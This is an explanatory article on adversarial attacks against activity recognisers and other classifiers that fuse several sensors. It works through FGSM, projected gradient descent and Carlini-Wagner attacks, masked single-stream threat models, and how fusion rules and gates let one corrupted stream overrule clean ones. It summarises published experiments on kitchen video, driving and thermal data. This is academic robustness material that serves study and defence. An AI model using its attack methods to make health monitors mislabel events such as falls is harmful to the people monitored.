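# Adversarial attacks on activity recognition that fuses several sensors

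## What does an activity recogniser fuse, and what can an attacker change?

Human activity recognition is the automatic classification of what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or washing dishes, from sensor readings. The readings may come from accelerometers and gyroscopes worn on the body, from electrodes that pick up the heart's electrical signal, or from microphones, cameras and radio equipment in the room. Activity recognition is usually applied in health monitoring, rehabilitation, elder care and smart homes. Many recognisers use several sensors at once. A stream is the set of readings from one kind of sensor in one place, such as the accelerometer at the ankle. Fusion is the step at which the classifier combines its streams into one decision.

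A small, calculated change to the input can make these classifiers return the wrong label, as it can with image classifiers. Using several sensors complicates the attack, because an attacker may control only some of the data streams while the others stay accurate. The main question in this field is whether the accurate streams protect the decision.

The harm from a wrong label depends on who acts on it. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a monitor that labels an old person's fall as sitting, so no alarm goes out. False exercise records could also end up in a medical file or an insurer's database. Both examples are hypothetical. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) cites a demonstrated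 attack on wearable sensors, which is evidence that outsiders can access the devices, but not that they can mislead a recogniser in daily use. The 2026 survey lists physical attacks on wearable motion sensors as unvalidated.

### From ten seconds of movement to a label

Much of the direct evidence on wearables rests on a single public dataset, MHealth. Ten volunteers wore three small sensor devices, on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, while doing 12 activities. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014) page, they stood, sat, lay down, walked, climbed stairs, cycled, jogged and ran for a minute each, then did 20 repetitions each of waist bends, arm raises, knee bends and jumps. The sessions took place outside the laboratory, and the volunteers were not told how to perform the activities. The dataset's creators filmed every session and used the video to label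 the data, as they explain in *Design, implementation and validation of a novel open framework for agile development*.

Each device took 50 readings a second. The chest device recorded acceleration along three axes and two leads of an electrocardiogram. The ankle and wrist devices each recorded acceleration, rate of turn (from a gyroscope) and magnetic field (from a magnetometer), all on three axes. This gives 5 channels on the chest and 9 on each limb, for a total of 23 channels in 8 sensor groups. The creators' recogniser computed four simple statistics from the accelerations alone over every two seconds and passed them to a decision tree. Later work feeds the raw readings of all 23 channels to a neural network.

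One such network appears in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), another preprint without peer review, in enough detail to follow a window from end to end. Ten seconds of data form a table of 500 rows and 23 columns, or 11,500 numbers. A new window starts every second, so neighbouring windows share nine seconds of movement. Before anything else happens, the system rescales each channel by the smallest and largest values in the training data:

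normalised reading = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Normalisation converts readings in metres per second squared, degrees per second and millivolts to fractions of each channel's range, mostly between 0 and 1, so attackers later state the size of their changes in these fractions too.

At each of the 500 time steps, the network's first layer multiplies the 23 values by learned weights and produces 128 features; a second layer does the same again. Pooling then keeps the larger value from each pair of neighbouring steps, which leaves 250. A long short-term memory network, a type that carries information forward from one step to the next, condenses the sequence into 256 numbers. The last layers turn those into logits, which are unbounded scores, one for each activity plus one spare class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities,

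pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. After training on eight of the volunteers, the network labelled 1,134 of 1,202 test windows correctly, or 94.3%. That figure deserves less weight than its decimal suggests. The 1,202 overlapping windows come from two people and a little over twenty minutes of recording.

### Why systems combine streams

A recogniser that uses only one device identifies some activities poorly. Kurniawan and colleagues trained one network on all three MHealth devices and a similar network on each device alone, then tested all four on the same two people, whose data was not used in training. The table gives recall, the percentage of an activity's windows that the model labels correctly.

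| Activity | Chest only | Wrist only | Ankle only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 48 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Sitting | 54 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Walking | 98 | 53 | 99 | 100 |
| Knee bends | 66 | 80 | 97 | 96 |
| Jogging | 94 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| Mean of all 12 activities | 84 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

The chest device does badly on standing and sitting, presumably because the trunk is upright and still in both. The wrist device misses almost half of the walking windows. The fused model corrects both weaknesses. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that recognition requires several devices. That is fair for the chest and wrist devices but rather strong for the ankle device, which alone averages about two points below the fused model and slightly beats it on knee bends. The ankle device, which their attack takes over, already provides most of the information on this dataset.

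Fusing sensors of different kinds gives a clearer gain. In *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*, Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026) used 61 hours of wrist motion, sound and humidity recordings from 20 people doing household activities. They scored models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances recall against false alarms and weights every activity equally. Motion alone reached 0.696, sound alone 0.734 and the best fused model 0.827, while humidity alone was nearly useless at 0.088. The improvement came mostly from quiet activities with distinctive hand movements. Compared with sound alone, fusion raised correct recognition of putting away dishes by 25 percentage points and of disinfecting hands by 24.

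### Early, middle and late fusion

Suppose a system has two streams, a and b. Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed readings into one input and trains a single classifier f on it, so the output is f(a, b). The MHealth network above works this way, since its first layer mixes all 23 channels. Middle fusion gives each stream its own encoder, a network that turns readings into learned features, and classifies the joined features, so the output is h(g₁(a), g₂(b)). Late fusion trains a complete classifier for each stream and combines only their class scores, for instance as a weighted average w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(b), or by majority vote.

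The labels are not standard. Mohamady and colleagues use "late fusion" for concatenating the encoders' features, which is middle fusion as just defined, and "decision fusion" for combining class scores.

*UL-DD* (2025), which presents a drowsiness dataset built from video and body signals, summarises the usual view: early fusion can pick up connections between streams but must handle more dimensions and more noise, late fusion tolerates noise in one stream but may miss relationships between streams, and middle fusion usually performs best but needs more computation. The household comparison partly supports this. Middle fusion by simply joining features scored 0.817, and a gated version, which learns how much weight to give each stream in each window, scored the 0.827 quoted above. Late fusion, which combined class scores, reached only 0.747. But one of the more elaborate middle-fusion methods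 also scored 0.747, so the stage of fusion does not determine accuracy by itself, and the comparison did not test early fusion. Tolerance of noise is also weak evidence of tolerance of attack, because an attacker can choose changes that cause errors, while noise is not aimed at causing them.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budget

Unlike interference, an adversarial perturbation δ is a change that an attacker computes so that the altered input x′ = x + δ gets the wrong label. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, point out that classifiers fail far more often on such inputs than on inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

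*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small changes to many readings can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a linear score by multiplying each of n readings by a weight and adding the results, and an attacker can change every reading by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by moving each reading by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This adds ε · m · n to the score, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so its effects cancel on average, whereas the attacker's changes all raise the score. A long input is therefore easier to attack than a short one.

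An attacker who controls only the ankle accelerometer can change 1,500 of the 11,500 numbers in an MHealth window. If the weights are of similar size, that gives about an eighth of the influence on the output that controlling the whole window would. This is only a starting estimate, because real networks are only roughly linear and their weights differ between channels.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It usually caps the largest change to any single reading, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Other measures add up the squared changes or count how many readings differ. Since ε refers to normalised data, its physical meaning depends on the scaling, and readers need to check the budget before they call a perturbation small. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an image classifier with a budget of 0.007, too small a change for anyone to see. Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled their inputs from −1 to 1 and allowed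 0.5, a quarter of the range. The 2025 preprint scales from 0 to 1 and allows 0.6, more than half the range a channel covered in training. If an acceleration channel filled the full ±6 g that the preprint gives for the sensor, 0.6 would amount to 7.2 g.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if a window of walking data gets any label other than walking, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance, such as sitting. Targeted attacks are harder, and they are the kind that matters to an attacker who wants to hide a particular event or invent one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted.

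### Three standard methods

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower a loss L, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. An attacker can use the same method but hold the weights fixed and change the input x. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each of the 11,500 numbers in x, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size:

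- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))
- targeted at class t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The sign changes because the untargeted form moves the input away from the true class, while the targeted form moves it towards the chosen class. The method takes little compute. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was designed for speed and does not search for the smallest sufficient change.

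Projected gradient descent takes many short steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each. For a targeted attack:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₖ, t)), −ε, ε)

The clip operation returns any value that exceeds the budget to the limit. The search starts from a random point within the budget, and attackers often repeat it from several such points. One of the attacks Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, the basic iterative method, is similar but has no random start. They ran it for 50 steps of 0.01 each, which add up to their budget of 0.5.

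The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Where the other two methods fix a budget and push as hard as it allows, this one looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t + κ, 0)

The first term penalises the size of the change. The second remains positive until the target class leads every other class by a margin κ. If walking has a logit of 6 and the target, sitting, has 2.5, then with κ = 0, g is 3.5, and it falls to zero once the two logits are equal. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds it by trying several values. The method is slower than projected gradient descent but typically gives smaller perturbations. It has no fixed ε, so a success rate means little without the size of the changes.

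### What the attacker can read, change and know

All three methods, as written, alter every channel. To confine them, researchers multiply the perturbation by a mask M, a table of the same shape as the window with ones in the columns that the attacker controls and zeros elsewhere:

x′ = x + M ⊙ δ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask M has ones in 3 of the 23 columns for the ankle accelerometer, and in 9 for the whole ankle device. An attack is single-stream if the mask allows changes to only one stream, and joint if it allows changes to two or more and those changes are computed together.

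The mask limits which channels an attacker can change, but not which he can read. The gradient for an ankle channel depends on the values in the chest and wrist channels at that moment, so an attacker who runs projected gradient descent with a mask still needs to read the entire window. A threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, therefore has to specify separately which streams he can read, which he can change, and what he knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box knowledge is plausible if the operator uses a public model, and Kurniawan and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a private model from its outputs.

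Studies that look alike can differ on all of this.

| Work | Reads | Changes | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and Ghasemzadeh | All inputs | All inputs | A substitute model in full; only the outputs of the target |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | One device | The same device | The target model in full |
| *A Hybrid Optimization Framework* | All 23 channels | One sensor group | The target model in full |

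Where the attacker changes the data also matters. In one experiment, Sah and Ghasemzadeh alter 45 statistics computed from each window and leave the readings unchanged. Someone who has broken into a wristband could not do that directly, because the statistics are computed later in the pipeline.

Attackers also differ in when they can change the data. One who computes a gradient over a full ten-second window must hold the data back until the window ends, then change it and send it on late. An attacker at the sensor must alter each reading before the next one arrives. Kurniawan and colleagues' ankle attack can do this because a network trained beforehand generates each change from the hacked device's readings up to that moment.

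## How does a change in one stream reach the fused decision?

Middle fusion, written h(g₁(a), g₂(b)) for two streams, extends to any number of them. With an encoder, or feature extractor, gᵢ for each stream xᵢ, and a fusion network h that turns the features zᵢ into class scores, the recogniser is

f(x) = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), …, gₖ(xₖ))

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* to study attacks on one stream at a time. Late fusion also fits this form, with an h that only combines class scores. Early fusion has no separate extractors, so it needs a separate explanation, which comes later.

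What an attacker has to overcome is the margin m, the logit of the true class minus the logit of its strongest rival. The label is right as long as m is above zero. If the attacker adds a small change δ to stream 1 and leaves the rest alone, the chain rule gives the effect on the margin:

Δm ≈ (∂m/∂z₁) · (∂g₁/∂x₁) δ

The factor (∂g₁/∂x₁) δ is the movement of the features, which depends only on the extractor. The factor ∂m/∂z₁ is the fusion network's weight on that movement. If a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the features by 2, and each unit of movement lowers the margin by 3, the margin falls by 6. The clean streams help by setting a high starting margin. If h is nonlinear, they can also raise or lower the weight on stream 1.

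The chain rule in this form holds only for small changes. Theorists bound the effect of larger ones with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch a change to its input. If the extractor has constant ℓ₁ and the fusion step has constant c₁, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can move the margin by at most c₁ · ℓ₁ · ‖δ‖.

Both factors differ between streams in practice. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint, estimates the extractors' constants for a model that recognises actions from sound and video at 8.74 for sound and 6.31 for video. These estimates come from particular clips, so the true maximum could be higher. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reports that the LanguageBind model fails completely on attacked video but keeps 16.2% accuracy on attacked thermal images. This is weak evidence that the thermal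 extractor is sturdier, because the thermal task has only two classes and guessing would score about 50%.

The clearest evidence about the fusion weight comes from attacks that skip the extractors. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) perturbed the features directly, one stream at a time, by the same fraction of each stream's feature size. The loss then rises by roughly that fraction times the size of the features times the size of the gradient. Accuracy still fell much further for some streams than for others, on one dataset of spoken opinions and another of humour, and the extractors cannot explain that difference.

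### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

Suppose three streams have separate classifiers that favour the true class over its rival by logit margins of 4, 3 and 2. A late-fusion system that averages the logits has a fused margin of 3. An attacker who controls the first stream can flip the result by lowering that stream's margin by more than 9, from 4 to below −5, since −5 + 3 + 2 = 0. Logits have no lower limit, so with a large enough perturbation budget or a sensitive enough feature extractor, the attacker can flip the result however good the other two streams are.

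The same system could instead average probabilities. With two classes, softmax turns a margin m into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so the true class gets 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88, or 0.94 on average. Pushing the first margin to −5 takes its probability to almost zero and lowers the average to 0.61. Pushing it to −50 also gives 0.61, so the decision doesn't change in either case.

Fusion rules differ in whether they limit how far one stream can move the fused score, whatever its readings are. In a weighted average of probabilities with fixed weights, the limit is the stream's weight. A majority vote also limits each stream's influence, because each stream has one vote. Multiplying the probabilities sets no limit, because it amounts to adding the logits, which are unbounded.

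An attacked stream can still change the fused decision even though its influence is bounded. At worst, it puts all its probability on the rival class, which gives the rival a lead of 1 in that stream. With equal weights, the true class then wins only if its leads in the clean streams add up to more than 1. In the example they are 0.91 and 0.76, which is enough. If the clean streams had margins of only 1 each, their leads would be 0.46 each and the attack would succeed. With only two equally weighted streams, the clean one can never outweigh an attacked one that puts all its probability on the rival.

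Yang, Lin and colleagues tested what they call mean fusion on kitchen videos and found that an attack on any one of three streams reduced its accuracy to almost zero. They describe the method as equivalent to soft voting, which more often means averaging probabilities, but for this task they averaged the logits. Their result agrees with the example for logits, but it does not show that averaging probabilities would fail in the same way.

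Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, put the logit case into a formula. For two streams with weights w, logit margins ξ, and constants τ that limit how fast each margin can change with its input, the smallest perturbation that can flip the decision has a size of at least

(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

If the attacker changes only stream 1, the denominator shrinks to w₁τ₁. In the three-stream example, the same argument gives 3 / (τ₁/3), or 9/τ₁. Reducing a stream's weight means the attacker must change that stream more, but the stream's influence remains unbounded.

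### Joined features

If the classifier that reads the joined features is a single linear layer, its logits are

W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃ + b

so each stream simply adds its own contribution. Leave out the constant b, and let the contributions to the margin be 4, 3 and 2. The total is 9, and the attacker must again push the first below −5. Joining features therefore has the same weakness as averaging logits, although the system has no separate classifiers.

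Some extractors limit their features. The output of a long short-term memory network, for example, always lies between −1 and 1. But the limit only helps if the shift it allows is small compared with the clean streams' contributions. Suppose such an extractor produces 256 features, and the weights that separate the true class from its rival average 0.1 in absolute value. Moving every feature from one extreme to the other would shift the margin by about 51, far more than the 9 the attacker needs.

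An attacker also has to read less data when fusion is additive. For a given pair of classes, the best direction in which to change stream 1 depends only on W₁ and g₁, not on the contents of the other streams. In the MHealth network described earlier, by contrast, the gradient for an ankle channel depends on the chest and wrist readings at the same moment. Consistent with the additive case, Yang, Lin and colleagues found that attacks computed on a single-stream model, without knowledge of the fusion step or the other inputs, also worked on fused models.

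If h has several layers, its output is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each stream. Which hidden units are active depends on the features from all the streams, so the clean streams can dampen or amplify a change in stream 1. Ordinary training does not make damping more likely than amplification.

### Gates and attention

A gate, which reads the features and weights the streams afresh in each window, sounds like a natural protection, because it could turn down a stream that looks wrong. It also gives the attacker another target. Write the fused margin as m = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + a₃m₃, where the weights a add up to 1 and depend on the features. The product rule then gives

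∂m/∂z₁ = a₁ · ∂m₁/∂z₁ + Σᵢ mᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂z₁

The first term is the effect of changing what stream 1 contributes, and the sum is the effect of changing the weights of all the streams.

With equal weights, the attacker in the example had to move the first margin from 4 to below −5. If the same perturbation also raises the first weight to 0.8 and leaves 0.1 for each of the others, the clean streams together contribute only 0.5. The first margin then has to fall only below about −0.63, which reduces the required shift from 9 to about 4.6. If the gate instead responds to the perturbation by lowering the first weight to 0.1 and splitting the remaining 0.9 equally between the other two, the first margin must fall below −22.5.

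Gates can also undo the protection that averaging probabilities provides. If the streams have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an attack drives the first stream's probability for the true class to zero, the weighted average for that class is 0.18 and the decision flips. A stream's weight limits its influence, but that limit offers little protection if the attacker can raise the weight. A gate trained only on clean data learns which stream tends to be informative, but not how to recognize tampering. In experiments by Yang, Lin and colleagues, even gates trained on attacked examples gave only partial protection.

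Attention works in a similar way. It gives stream i a score sᵢ, computed by comparing a vector called a query with another, called a key, that comes from the stream's own features. The weights are then

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Because of the exponential, small changes in score have large effects on the weights. If three streams start with equal scores, raising the first by 2.1 gives it a weight of 0.8. Unless the design limits the scores, an attacker can push the weight close to 1.

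*CLARGA* (2025) presents a method that combines any set of streams through attention, and bounds how far the output can move when a placeholder replaces stream k. The bound is K · L · βₖ · ‖xₖ‖, where L and K are the Lipschitz constants of the extractor and the classifier, and βₖ is the stream's fusion weight. The proof treats the attention coefficients as fixed, so it ignores the sum in the product rule above. This may be an acceptable simplification when a stream drops out, but it omits the main danger when an attacker is trying to raise the attention weight of a corrupted stream.

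Transformers, which stack many attention layers, spread the change further. After one layer, the wrist features already contain some content from the ankle, and the next layer mixes them again. There may be no clean features left when they reach the classifier. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, acknowledge that their theory, discussed below, does not cover a transformer in which both inputs influence every token.

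### Early fusion into a recurrent network

Early fusion mixes the sensor streams in the first layer. In the MHealth network, each of that layer's 128 features is a weighted sum over all the channels, so a change to the ankle accelerometer's three channels can alter every feature. Later layers receive only these sums, which don't separate out the ankle's contribution, so none of them can simply switch that stream off.

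The long short-term memory layer then carries the change forward in time. It keeps a memory c, which it updates at every step:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ nₜ

Here nₜ is the new content, the input gate iₜ sets how much of it to store, and the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. A change that enters the memory at one step is multiplied by every later forget gate. If those gates stay at 0.99, 13% of the change remains after 200 steps; at 0.95, practically none does. After pooling, the MHealth network's memory layer has 25 steps per second of recording, so 200 steps cover eight seconds. How long the effect of brief tampering lasts therefore depends on the forget gate values the network has learned to produce.

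A corrupted stream can also affect the decision indirectly, through the network's gates. The network computes these from the mixed features and its own previous output, so a corrupted ankle reading can close the input gate just as the wrist makes a movement that would help identify the activity, or lower the forget gate and erase what was already in memory. The wrist readings are accurate, but the information in them never reaches the classifier. The final output is bounded, as noted above, but no part of it is reserved for the clean streams.

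*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the available comparison of early and later fusion. It tested two versions of a model that detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera and a laser scanner. The early-fusion version stacked the channels at the input, while the other joined features from separate extractors. The early-fusion version resisted attacks on the whole camera image better, and the two were nearly equal under the other attacks. Both were usually more robust than a detector with one sensor. The model works on single images and has no memory, so the result may not hold for recurrent networks. But it does show that early mixing need not make a model weaker, perhaps because a first layer that receives all the channels can also learn to check them against each other.

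### How training makes a model lean on one stream

*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows with a linear example that the weight a fused model gives each stream is partly arbitrary. Suppose the correct output is z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃. Both sensors measure z₃, the most important quantity, while only the first measures z₁ and only the second measures z₂. A model can divide the weight of 10 on z₃ between the two sensors in any proportion and still be perfectly accurate on clean data.

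Models that split the weight differently between the two sensors are not equally robust, even though tests on clean data cannot distinguish them. If a model splits the weight 5 and 5, an attacker who can change each reading of one sensor by ε can move the output by 6ε, whichever sensor they control. If it splits the weight 1 and 9, the attacker can move the output by 2ε through the first sensor and by 10ε through the second.

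The example shows that a lopsided model is possible, but not that training produces one. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution splits the shared weight equally. They also conclude that if the two sensors' private contributions are reasonably balanced, ordinary training against attacks on both sensors at once can protect against attacks on one. This is a weak assurance because, by their own derivation, an attacker who controls both sensors can move the output by 12ε under either split. Such training therefore doesn't favor 5 and 5 over 1 and 9.

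Joint training can also make a deep network rely too much on one stream, because the training signal for every extractor is scaled by the same error, the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one. In a two-class problem, that error starts at about 0.5. Once the easiest stream alone reaches a margin of 4, the error falls to 0.018, which makes the signal to the other extractors about 28 times weaker. Those extractors stop improving before they have learned all they could. Yang, Wei and colleagues call the result modality preference, meaning that the model relies on the stream that became reliable enough first and tends not to learn more from the others.

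### What the preference does to robustness

Yang, Wei and colleagues analyse two extractors whose joined features feed a linear classifier. For each stream they define three quantities. The representation margin ζ is the distance of the stream's features from the boundary between the true class and its rival. The integration factor c is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights, so c · ζ is the stream's contribution to the fused margin. The constant τ limits how fast ζ can change with the input. If the attacker changes only stream 1, the smallest perturbation that can flip the decision has a size of at least

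(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

where β is a constant that does not depend on the input. The numerator is the whole fused margin and is the same whichever stream the attacker chooses. The denominator is the product of the two factors from the chain rule, and Yang, Wei and colleagues call it the stream's vulnerability indicator. The stream with the largest indicator has the weakest guarantee.

Ignoring β, the bound is the sum of two terms, ζ₁/τ₁ + c₂ζ₂/(c₁τ₁). The first is the protection stream 1 would have by itself. The second is the protection the clean stream adds, which shrinks as the model relies more on stream 1.

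In the three-stream example, the streams contribute 4, 3 and 2 to the fused margin. Suppose that a perturbation of size 1 to the first stream can move the margin by at most 30. The attacker then needs a perturbation of at least 9/30, or 0.30, of which 0.13 comes from the first stream's own margin and 0.17 from the other two. Suppose instead that training had raised the weight on the first stream and neglected the rest, giving contributions of 7, 1 and 1. The fused margin is still 9, so the model looks just as confident on clean data. But a perturbation of size 1 can now move the margin by up to 52.5, so the lower bound falls to 0.17, of which the other two streams provide only 0.04.

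A preference is most dangerous when the preferred stream is also sensitive, with a large τ. Training does not prevent this combination, because it selects streams that separate the classes well on clean data, regardless of how easily an attacker can move them.

The experiments fit the theory, with reservations. On the sound-and-video dataset Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the preferred sound stream cut a standard model's accuracy from 64.3% to 11.0%, while attacking the video cut it only to 61.6%. Removing the sound left accuracy at 23.0%, so attacking the sound did more harm than removing it. However, the attacks used the same numerical budget for sound and images, which may not allow equally large changes in such different data. In Zhang and Zhang's estimates from the same dataset, sound is also the more sensitive stream, but only by about 39%. If their model resembles this one, most of the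 gap in accuracy between the two attacks must come from the fusion weights or the scaling of the budget.

Zhang and Zhang extend the bound to any number of streams. They also show that training can change the quantities in the bound. A method that discards training examples with a suspect stream lowered the sound extractor's estimated constant from 8.74 to 4.83 and raised the average margin from 1.82 to 2.67. Their accuracy tests used random noise and missing streams, so they do not measure the model's accuracy under attack.

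None of these measurements comes from wearable sensors. On MHealth, the ankle device alone recognises activities far better than the chest device, so a network trained on both might well rely more on the ankle. According to the theory, the ankle would then be the better stream to attack, but only if its channels are also sensitive to small changes, which recall on clean data does not measure.

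## Can one corrupted stream overrule the clean ones?

Clean streams increase the margin an attacker must overcome, but the formulas cannot show whether they increase it enough in a recogniser trained on real data. Yang, Lin and colleagues found that an attack on any one of three streams was enough to make a fused model fail. Wang and colleagues found that fused models usually withstand such attacks better than single-sensor models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used attacks of different strength and compared the attacked models with different baselines.

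### Attacks on a kitchen-video recogniser

Yang, Lin and colleagues ran their activity-recognition test on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 first-person clips filmed in kitchens. For each clip, the recogniser has to pick one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. It uses three streams: the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, computed from the video. The sound is represented as a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Each stream has its own network that extracts features, and a fusion network joins the features and picks the verb and the noun. A second version has a complete classifier for each stream and averages their logits.

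The researchers trained both versions on clean data, then attacked one stream at a time with full knowledge of the model. They used ten steps of projected gradient descent to raise the combined verb and noun loss, and counted any wrong label as a success. The perturbation budget was 8/256 for the frames and the flow, about 3% of a pixel's range. The spectrogram's budget was 0.8 on a different scale, so the two aren't directly comparable.

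The table gives the percentage of clips whose verb the model identified correctly. The last column gives this percentage for a model trained and tested on only the two clean streams.

| Stream attacked | Joined features | Averaged logits | Two clean streams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 56.8 | – |
| Video frames | 0.1 | 0.3 | 55.8 |
| Optical flow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Audio | 0.1 | 0.4 | 53.9 |

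Noun accuracy also fell, from 42.1% to 0.0% with joined features, whichever stream the attacker chose. Random guessing among 126 verbs would be right 0.8% of the time. The attacked models did worse because the attack steers them away from the correct verb, even with two accurate streams.

When the attacker changed the frames or the sound, the recogniser would have done much better using only the clean optical flow, which gives 53.2% on verbs by itself. Yang, Lin and colleagues had expected the two clean streams to give the fused three-stream model at least some advantage over a single-stream model under the same attack, but they found no significant advantage on this task.

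The two versions appear equally vulnerable in the table, but under attack, averaging logits more often keeps the correct verb among the model's five highest-scoring verbs. Without an attack, the correct verb is in the top five for about 86% of clips in both versions. Under attack, that share falls to 21–25% with joined features and 48–64% with averaged logits. The higher share with averaging is little help to a system that acts only on the top label, but it could matter to one that passes several candidates to a person.

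### Attacks made without the fusion step

White-box attacks are harder to carry out than their results suggest, because the attacker needs the whole model and all the clean readings. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore tested an attack on one stream that used neither the fusion step nor the other two inputs. They trained a simple classifier on the stream's features, computed a perturbation that fooled this classifier, and fed the perturbed stream to the fused model together with the two clean ones. Verb accuracy fell to 0.5–1.5% when the model joined features and to 0.4–2.3% when it averaged logits.

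This attacker still needs the feature extractor's parameters, because he computes gradients through it. Assuming he has them is realistic when a developer builds on a public extractor and keeps only the last layers private, but much less so when the developer trains everything in house.

Another of their tests bypassed the extractor and changed each feature directly, by at most 3 units. Verb accuracy dropped to 0.3% or less for every stream. The fusion step is therefore vulnerable to corrupted features, even without an extractor that exaggerates small changes in its input. Whether 3 units is a large change depends on the normal size of the features, and a more robust extractor might prevent an attacker from changing them that much.

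Targeted attacks, which tried to make the model output the verb and noun of a clip chosen at random from the dataset, did less damage, at least by the researchers' measure. The model still named the true verb for 16% to 19% of clips with joined features and 23% to 25% with averaged logits. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to targets that happened to match the true label. But such matches should be about equally common in both versions, so they cannot explain why accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher with averaging. Failed attacks probably account for part of the difference.

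The accuracies in the table measure how often the model still predicted the true label, so they don't show how often a targeted attack would succeed, such as one meant to make a fall register as sitting. The near-zero values show that corrupting one stream can prevent correct predictions on this dataset, but forcing a particular wrong label is harder.

### Cameras with laser scanners and heat sensors

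The opposing evidence comes from driving rather than activity recognition. Wang and colleagues compared the two fused detectors described earlier with a camera-only detector and one that uses only LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to thousands of points. All four detectors share the same basic design and draw boxes around the objects they find. To keep the fused versions from favouring the camera, the researchers trained every network from scratch instead of starting from one already trained on photographs.

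They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On 202 clean frames from the Waymo driving dataset, early fusion scored 0.361, the version that joined features scored 0.350, the camera alone scored 0.322, and the LiDAR alone scored 0.238. The attacker changed either the camera's pixels or the positions of the LiDAR's points. Some attacks covered the whole scene, while others stayed inside the boxes around cars to imitate what someone could do by altering a real vehicle.

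The fused detectors generally outperformed the single-sensor detector under the same attack. The largest differences were that early fusion resisted attacks on the whole camera image much better than the camera-only detector did, and both fused versions resisted attacks on the LiDAR far better than the LiDAR-only detector did. Wang and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern on KITTI, another driving dataset.

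A smaller study, also outside activity recognition, suggests the opposite. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal image. With a perturbation budget of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, projected gradient descent on the colour image alone cut the score to 53% of its clean value, and on the thermal image alone to 55%. With a budget of 40, the figures were 29% and 33%. The network's average recall over the nine classes was then 0.117 and 0.133, barely above the 0.111 it would get by labelling every pixel as background.

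Yu and colleagues conclude that the fused network is as vulnerable as a single-sensor network, but they report no results for a single-sensor network, so their results show only that the attacks damage the fused one. Their results also suggest that the stronger attack, projected gradient descent, was not at full strength. With a budget of 10 on the colour image, it did less harm than the one-step fast gradient sign method, although it should normally do at least as much because it can adjust its direction over several steps.

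### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Wang and colleagues test whether a fused model does better than a single-sensor model when the attacker hits the same sensor in both. This test is easy to pass, especially for LiDAR, because the LiDAR-only detector is already weak and has no other input, while the fused detector still receives an accurate camera image. Yang, Lin and colleagues also compare the attacked model with what its clean streams could achieve alone. A fused detector can easily beat an attacked LiDAR-only detector and still do worse than its camera stream would alone.

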